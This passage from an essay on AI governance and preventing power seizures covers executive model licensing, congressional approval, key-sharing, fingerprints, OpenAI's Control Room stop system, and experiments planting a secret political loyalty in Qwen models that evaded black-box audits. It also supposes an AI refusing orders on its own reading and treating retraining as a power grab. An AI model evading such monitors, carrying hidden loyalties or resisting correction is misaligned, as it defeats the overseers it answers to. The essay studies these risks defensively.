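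OpenAI's directors had full legal authority in 2023 but could not make their decision last. In 2026, the US executive branch was in almost the opposite position, controlling some model releases without a formal licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

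A developer may legally refuse to join a voluntary framework, but after those 19 days, few would expect a refusal to be without consequences. Lawfare's analysis therefore treats the result as a licensing system in practice, but without the published criteria, deadlines and appeals that a licensing law would normally contain. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

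The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The president can create such a group, replace its leader or change its job without a vote in Congress.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the people in charge | Who outside the administration reviews decisions | Who can say no |
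|---|---|---|---|
| Early access to models | The president | Nobody, as far as the public knows | Developers on paper, at some risk |
| Export controls on a model | The president, with Senate approval for senior officials | Courts, within narrow limits | The president, or Congress by passing a law |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president | Nobody, as far as the public knows | The president |

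The same person is the appointer in every row of the table and could use these three seemingly separate institutions together. An administration that wanted to favour one developer could study its rivals' models before release, delay them on security grounds and ask intelligence officials to supply the reasons. No public evidence shows that anyone has done this. The June withdrawal may have been justified, and a government should be able to stop a dangerous model quickly. But outsiders would have trouble noticing if officials misused these powers.

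Courts, the most obvious outside check, offer limited protection. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law in this area, exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules on judicial review. A company can still challenge an order as unconstitutional, but the case can take months, and a model may be out of date by then.

Judges have disagreed in a related dispute. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government in March 2026. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a California court found in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech,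 but that an appeals court in September upheld another, based on a different law, by two votes to one.

The appeals court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This is the guardian problem from the government's side, since an army that uses a company's AI formally commands that AI, but the company may be able to change how it behaves. The Pentagon has a reason to want that influence removed, but a developer that can refuse also gives the public one of its few remaining checks on what the government does with AI.

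### Asking Congress first

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that the executive branch get Congress's approval before using AI for the tasks most open to abuse. O'Keefe reasons from the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. The Senate does not vote on ordinary civil servants, partly because there are too many of them and each can do only limited harm. If a few AI systems did the work of a whole department, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of the person in charge.

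The process would work like this:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases". O'Keefe's candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military inside the country.
2. It bans AI from those tasks by default, with exceptions for narrow systems and for testing and development.
3. The president submits a detailed proposal for a particular system, covering its safeguards, its test results, who may use it and which later changes the government may make.
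4. Congress negotiates and, if satisfied, passes an ordinary law that permits that system and no other.
5. Officials who wilfully use AI without approval face civil and criminal penalties, as do companies that wilfully help them.

Congress could instead write general rules in advance, such as a requirement that government AI obey the law. O'Keefe supports such rules but thinks they cannot be enough, because every law has gaps and a capable AI system will be good at finding them. Judging one finished system is easier than foreseeing every decision its designers will make. Legislators could question officials about a system's behaviour in testing, much as senators ask about a nominee's past conduct.

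The main strength of O'Keefe's plan is that a government AI system cannot start unless Congress acts. Its supporters have to organise and win the agreement of people whom the president does not appoint, whereas under the arrangements of 2026 its opponents have to organise to stop it. That protection is weaker when the president's party controls both houses and its members fear crossing him.

Once Congress has approved a system, withdrawing approval takes another law, which the president can veto, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A president could therefore obtain approval while behaving well and later keep the system with the support of just over a third of one house. O'Keefe suggests expiry dates for particularly risky systems. The veto is a good reason to have every approval expire, perhaps after two years, so that the president needs a new majority to keep the system.

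The ban would also be hard to enforce. The Justice Department would normally prosecute officials who broke it, but the department answers to the president, who can also pardon them. Companies may be easier to deter. A supplier has to consider the next administration and civil penalties, and its engineers can refuse to install a system that Congress has not approved.

O'Keefe takes seriously the objection that Congress is too divided and knows too little to make these decisions, and proposes a Congressional AI Research Office as a remedy. The office would have its own experts and secure computers, so it would not depend on the executive branch for information. The majority and minority parties would each have their own staff and would share some others. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the office would let Congress form its own view in a larger share of cases. The minority's staff could also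 act as the devil's advocates James Kwak recommends, since they would have a political reason to look for what the majority had missed.

Approval could take months, but that delay is easier to accept here than in a body that has to halt a dangerous model overnight, because a government can usually keep investigating crimes with people while it waits. Congress could also allow routine security updates in advance. Changes that only look routine would be harder to handle. Under a loosely written law, replacing the underlying model with a newer one might count as maintenance, even though the new model could have a secret loyalty that the old one lacked.

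The ban would also not cover companies' own use of AI. Stix and colleagues found in 2025 that governance of the systems developers use internally appeared to be absent, and they recommended that companies tell selected government agencies about these systems' capabilities and safeguards before using them. Officials who could not get approval might ask a friendly developer to run the same analysis on its own computers and send them the results. To prevent this, Congress would have to extend the ban to work that others do on the government's behalf.

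## Controls placed in the AI system itself

A legal ban on unapproved government AI does little if officials won't enforce it. Designers can instead build a rule into the computers that run the AI, so that orders breaking the rule have no effect. For example, a member's certificate can expire when their term ends.

Engineers can remove the controls they install, so none is absolute. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still expects them to help, partly because removing some of them takes more than one person. Leaders may also never seriously consider seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity, and good controls make such opportunities rarer.

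### Approval by several people

The simplest technical control requires several people to sign an order digitally before the computers carry it out. An oversight body would need this most for orders to change a model or to run a version without the usual guardrails. Engineers would submit the exact change they proposed, and training could not start until the approvers had reviewed and signed it. Each approval to run a model without guardrails would specify a named user, a purpose and an end date.

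Requiring another person's signature for each new model would have made it harder for Nathan Reeves, the project director in Forethought's fictional coup, to act alone, because he had replaced most of the people with AI. Forethought adds that a developer's security should be robust even against its senior executives. This standard is demanding because executives can usually tell the security staff to make an exception.

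If a company makes 200 changes a day, and two reviewers must each spend 15 minutes on every change before signing it, reviewing takes 100 hours of work a day. People with that workload soon start approving things they haven't read. A better rule would require signatures only for changes to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its spec, its guardrails or the systems that monitor it.

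OpenAI adopted a version of this in 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.) According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the process works like this:

1. The training team writes a case that the run is safe, covering how it trains the model to behave well, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
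2. A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every run it affects.

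OpenAI was still putting these steps into practice when it published them, and it describes full safety cases as a goal. The steps are still stricter than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, under which an advisory group recommended safeguards and the company's leadership could approve or reject them. One worried official can now stop a run without winning a vote. But the chief executive can replace that official, so the process protects much better against a reckless training team than against the head of the company.

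### Splitting a key

Key-sharing relies on mathematics, so it does not depend on an administrator the way approval software does. An encrypted model cannot be used without its key. Designers can divide the key among *n* people so that any *k* of them can rebuild it together, while any smaller group learns nothing about the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two holders should be able to recover it. The designers choose a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 4*x*, and give each holder one point on it: (1, 11), (2, 15), (3, 19) and so on. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. A holder with only (1, 11) can draw a line from it to any height on the axis, so one point doesn't rule out any key.

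If three holders must agree, the designers use a parabola, which takes three points to determine. For any *k* they use

*y* = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹

where *s* is the key and the other coefficients are random. Real systems do this with huge whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that the size of a share gives no hint about the key.

Key-sharing stops a member, or a thief who has broken into one member's safe, from unlocking the model alone. But members can also lock themselves out if too many of them lose their shares, fall ill or board long flights. If each of ten holders is reachable at short notice 80% of the time, at least six will answer 97% of the time, but at least eight will answer only 68% of the time. This is another drawback of a high threshold.

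Rebuilding a key also gives the whole key to whoever runs the computer that rebuilds it. With threshold signatures, *k* holders can approve a single instruction without ever putting the key together. This suits an oversight body better, because its members will usually want to authorise one training run or one test rather than everything the key could unlock. The holders still need to understand what they are signing.

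### Nuclear launch crews and the internet's root key

The American armed forces have used a two-person rule for nuclear weapons for decades. Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each of the two people present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In an underground launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys together, on switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Five centres share control of a squadron of 50 missiles. A launch normally requires commands from the crews of two centres, four officers in all, and the other centres can block a launch they believe is unauthorised.

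These precautions protect the country from a rogue crew but not from a rogue president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. The crews check that an order is genuine but have no say in whether it is wise. An AI body that copied these precautions would have to apply them to its leaders as well as its technicians.

Commanders may also resent controls that could slow them down. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years kept the lock codes for Minuteman missiles at eight zeros because it worried more about delay than about an unauthorised launch. The Air Force denied it. If Blair was right, the locks gave almost no protection, and the civilians who had ordered them did not know.

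A closer precedent for key-sharing is the ceremony that protects the internet's root zone, the directory computers use to find every address ending in .com, .org and so on. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the directory, has a master key that lets computers detect forged entries, and keeps copies at two secure sites, in California and Virginia. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, called crypto officers, and at least three must take part before anyone can use the key. Another seven volunteers hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and five of them are needed to restore a backup.

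About four times a year, staff and volunteers meet at one of the sites and follow a published script to approve the next three months of working keys. Auditors attend, and anyone can watch online. The system has run since 2010, although a jammed safe delayed one meeting by several days in February 2020.

Two months later, the pandemic kept the volunteers at home. Some of them sent ICANN the keys to the boxes that held their smart cards, and staff carried out the ceremony while the volunteers watched by video. The staff approved nine months of working keys instead of three, in case nobody could travel. This improvisation was sensible and public, but for one day employees of a single organisation physically held everything they needed to carry out the ceremony. An AI oversight body should decide in advance how its members will approve orders remotely. Otherwise it would have to improvise during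 a crisis, when a plotter could most easily influence the arrangements.

The root ceremony's task is also easier because it is narrow and scripted, and computers all over the world would detect a bad signature. An AI oversight body would have to make unfamiliar decisions quickly, and someone who misused an AI system in private might leave no sign visible to outsiders.

### Fingerprints and logs

Approving a model achieves little if somebody can swap it afterwards. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, helps prevent this. The code is typically 64 characters long, however large the file is, and changing any one of a model's billions of numbers produces a completely different code. When auditors approve a model, they can record its fingerprint and give copies to several institutions, such as a court, a legislature and a second auditor. The servers then check the model's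 fingerprint against the recorded one before loading it.

If the approved model's fingerprint is recorded in several places, a plotter who secretly fine-tuned the model would also have to change those records. Computing a fingerprint takes little processing, but every legitimate update needs a new approval, including urgent security fixes. The instructions and software around a model also affect what it does, so they need fingerprints too. A matching fingerprint shows only that the model is the one the auditors examined, so it would still match if they had missed a secret loyalty.

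Fingerprints can also protect logs. If each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before it, nobody can change an old entry without breaking the chain from that point on. 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines require the company to keep tamper-proof records of what its AI agents do in training, testing and internal use. Employees can apply to see the original records during an investigation into a serious incident.

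Opening the logs to every member, as the committee in *AI 2027* does, creates far more reading than people can manage. If the AI has a million interactions a day and 50 staff each read 100 chosen at random, they will see 0.5% of the total. If a plot took 200 interactions, there would still be a 63% chance that a reader saw at least one of them, but the reader would have to recognise an innocent-looking request as part of a plot. Members could use an AI model, preferably from a different developer, to search the rest.

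Open logs also give more people access to dangerous information, such as the details of a new cyberweapon. The body could restrict the most sensitive entries to a secure reading room and record who looks at what. That record could also help expose a plotter, who would have good reason to keep checking what the others have found.

### OpenAI's Control Room and the order to stop

A body that discovers something alarming in the logs needs to be able to stop the system. In November 2026 OpenAI described how it now does this for its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that tracks every research job that runs a model, including training, testing and data processing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps:

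1. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, they can raise an alert or pause the job themselves.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the server checks whether it still has permission and turns it down.

The delay of up to 35 seconds happens because servers briefly store earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests until it works again. By November, Control Room covered all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company was extending it to other research. OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking down the models it offers to the public.

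The 35 seconds start after the decision to intervene, which can itself take far longer, as it did during the attack on Hugging Face. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) connects the new system with an alert that failed to produce the expected stop. To address this, a training run pauses automatically under OpenAI's September guidelines if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that a job also stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. These rules are valuable because they don't depend on an engineer being willing to interrupt an expensive run.

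**Who may order a stop.** Stopping a research job by mistake usually wastes some hours of work, while letting a dangerous one continue could do permanent harm, so it makes sense to let many people stop a job. If each of 100 people did so needlessly once every eight years, the developer would have about one false alarm a month. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that staff who fear retaliation could stay anonymous by having someone else represent them in a formal dispute process, which would have to settle the disagreement rather than just record it.

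Restarting a job should be harder than halting it, and the person who wanted the job should not be able to restart it alone. If the chief executive can lift any halt, the system will stop other people's secret projects but not the chief executive's. The senior leaders who can veto a training run at OpenAI are all employees, so they are poorly placed to keep a job stopped against the chief executive's wishes. The guidelines let the board's safety committee see the safety cases, but this gives the committee much less power than requiring its consent before a job restarts. An oversight body could require both its own approval and an outside auditor's to lift a contested halt.

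Members could also abuse the power to stop AI. A plotter could halt the models that auditors use while leaving a private project running, or threaten to switch off systems that hospitals and power stations rely on. Having models refuse every request when the control system fails is reasonable for research but could be disastrous for those services. To guard against abuse, every member should see each halt at once, and the control system should have no authority over the auditors' computers.

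Governments may soon want their own kill switch for AI. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that American lawmakers were stepping up efforts that August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. An official with such a switch could halt a company whose leaders refused to stop, but could also halt one company and spare its rival. A law should therefore require the government to justify each halt to a judge within days.

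### An AI that refuses to help with a coup

The controls described so far limit who can give an order. If all ten members of an oversight body vote to postpone an election and have the AI spy on the opposition, they have enough signatures and enough shares of the key, and nobody on the body will object to what the logs contain. Protecting against the whole body requires limiting what the AI will do, no matter who gives the order.

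Forethought proposes that developers use their model specs and government contracts to require AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. Systems that do AI research would also refuse to help anyone get around security or insert a secret loyalty. This would restore some of the protection that people provide when they refuse illegal orders.

An AI system that only has to obey the law could still help with a coup. The law may not forbid every step towards one, and people in power can change the law or have friendly judges reinterpret it. Most of the presidents who overstayed their terms did one or the other, and an AI that only obeyed the current law would have helped them draft the amendments. The system's rules would also have to explicitly forbid the acts that matter most, such as cancelling an election, disabling an audit or concealing a model's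 real loyalties.

The main drawback is that the AI may refuse a legitimate order, which is serious in a war, and Forethought expects armies to resist these controls. Military AI in 2025 was designed to follow instructions, and human operators were responsible for making sure those instructions were legal. An autonomous system would sometimes have to refuse an order even when a commander insisted it was lawful, and people may not want to trust an AI with that judgement.

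A leader could also use AI to write a legal justification that persuades the other systems to cooperate. People fall for clever arguments too, but they differ enough that somebody in a large army will probably object. Thousands of copies of one model are likely to react the same way, so an argument that convinces one may convince them all. Using models from several suppliers would reduce this danger. Forethought also recommends that several independent groups try to make each system break its rules before anyone relies on it.

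### Who decides what the rules mean

Forethought asks what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal. The question is harder when one of those authorities controls the AI.

Suppose an oversight body's charter lets it take over a developer's computing power "in an emergency", and seven of its ten members declare that a rival country's progress is an emergency. If the AI accepts the body's interpretation of its own charter, those seven members can give themselves almost any power by claiming that the charter allows it. If the AI relies only on its own interpretation, it might rightly refuse. But if it is wrong and the members' own country really is under attack, nobody can correct it, and it may treat an attempt to retrain it as part of a power grab.

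| Who interprets the rules | Attraction | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The oversight body | Quick, and people stay in charge | Members can authorise their own seizure of power |
| The AI alone | Members can't bend the rules | Nobody can correct a mistake, and every copy may make it |
| A court | Independent of the body | It may take months, and a leader may have packed it |
| Several institutions that must agree | Capturing one is not enough | They may deadlock in a real emergency |
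| Nobody, because the rules are a fixed list of forbidden acts | Leaves little to argue about | The list will omit something |

Some of these dangers are familiar. Courts have helped presidents overstay their terms, and a fixed list would have gaps, as O'Keefe expects of any law. Deadlock could also be dangerous, because the loyal 10% of systems in Davidson's scenario could win while the others did nothing.

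The most promising compromise would let the AI refuse an order on its own reading of the rules and report the dispute to people outside the body, but require human approval for any bolder action. The body could not overrule a refusal that concerned its own powers. A court and a legislative committee could do so together, within a fixed number of days, and the AI would have to accept their decision, including a decision to retrain it.

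In the example, the seven members would not get the computing power that night. They could still order a temporary pause, which gives them no new capabilities, and put their case to the court and the committee the next morning. If the emergency were real, the country would lose a day or two. That might be too long in an attack, so the charter should list a few defensive measures that the body can order immediately.

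This arrangement also has weaknesses. A leader who controlled both the court and the committee could use them to make the AI cooperate. Refusal can also be a form of power, since an AI that declines to work can paralyse the government of a country that depends on it for basic services. And whoever trains the AI influences what it regards as an emergency, which the public would find very hard to check. The compromise still has a clear advantage over the simpler options, because the people who want more power never decide whether the rules allow it.

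### Searching for secret loyalties

A model that can reproduce all the right rules may still have a secret loyalty to someone. Forethought therefore wants auditors to examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it. A successful audit would catch a loyalty before it spread to later models or the army. Audits require giving outsiders access to a company's most valuable secrets, and they take computing power and time that the developer would rather use for the next model.

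In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested how well people could find a hidden objective in an AI model. They trained the model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, the only one that could question the model but not study its weights or training data, failed. The experiment did not test whether the teams could find a hidden loyalty to a person.

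Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, ran a similar test on loyalty to a particular politician. They trained three sizes of Qwen, a Chinese model with downloadable weights (1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters). The models were meant to behave normally unless a user had already expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician, in which case they were meant to encourage the user to act on those views, even violently.

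After training, all three models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new test conversations meant to trigger it. They showed it in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views, and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty from the outside, by questioning the models and reading their answers. They used five techniques, such as asking about the loyalty directly or starting an answer for the model to finish, and collected 30 responses for each. They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations, for 20 audits of each model. They repeated all of this with five levels of prior knowledge:

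| What the auditor knew | Result of the five questioning techniques |
|---|---|
| The model might have a hidden objective | Detected in 0% of responses |
| It might have a secret loyalty | 0% |
| It might have one, and which situations triggered it | 0% |
| It might have one, and which politician it favoured | 0–17%, depending on the model and technique |

At the fifth level, the auditor knew both the politician and the trigger and only had to confirm the loyalty, which was still difficult. Petri drew out loyal behaviour in 40–50% of its conversations with the three trained models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before Lamerton and Roger had trained it, because it could be led to say almost anything.

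These results are discouraging but come from small samples. Each model gave 150 responses at each of the first three levels, and no detections in 150 responses is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%. An audit of a frontier model could ask many thousands of questions. The models were also far smaller than frontier systems, and their loyalty was harder to find because it appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the original tests. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with more resources could make the loyalty more reliable.

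Checking the training data offered a better chance of detection. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples with ordinary conversations and had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random samples for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, five of the seven samples with the worst rating were harmful. When about 3% was harmful, one in three of the worst-rated samples was. At the higher level, a sample of 100 should contain 12 or 13 harmful examples, so the monitor missed many of them, but finding one is enough to start an investigation. More sophisticated attackers may be able to disguise their data, so this is a good first check but doesn't guarantee detection.

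Lamerton and Roger did not try to detect the loyalty by examining the models' internals. Other researchers have found cruder hidden triggers that way, which is a reason to give auditors the weights, although nobody has shown that it would work for a well-hidden loyalty in a frontier model. *AuditBench* (2026) tests different auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that what an automated auditor uncovers can depend on the context its users give it. That fits the Qwen results, in which auditors detected the loyalty only when they knew the politician's name, and then only a few times.

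Auditors checking an oversight body's AI for hidden loyalties have an unusual advantage because they can list the likely suspects. The people best placed to corrupt the AI are the body's own members, the developer's executives and a few senior officials. Testing 30 names in 100 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 60,000 conversations, which an automated auditor could manage. An auditor who suspected nobody in particular might have to test 1,000 names in 1,000 situations, which would take 20 million. The list would miss a loyalty to someone unexpected, such as a member's business partner, and auditors would still need the training data because even the right name often revealed nothing. Members should not be allowed to remove their own names from the list.
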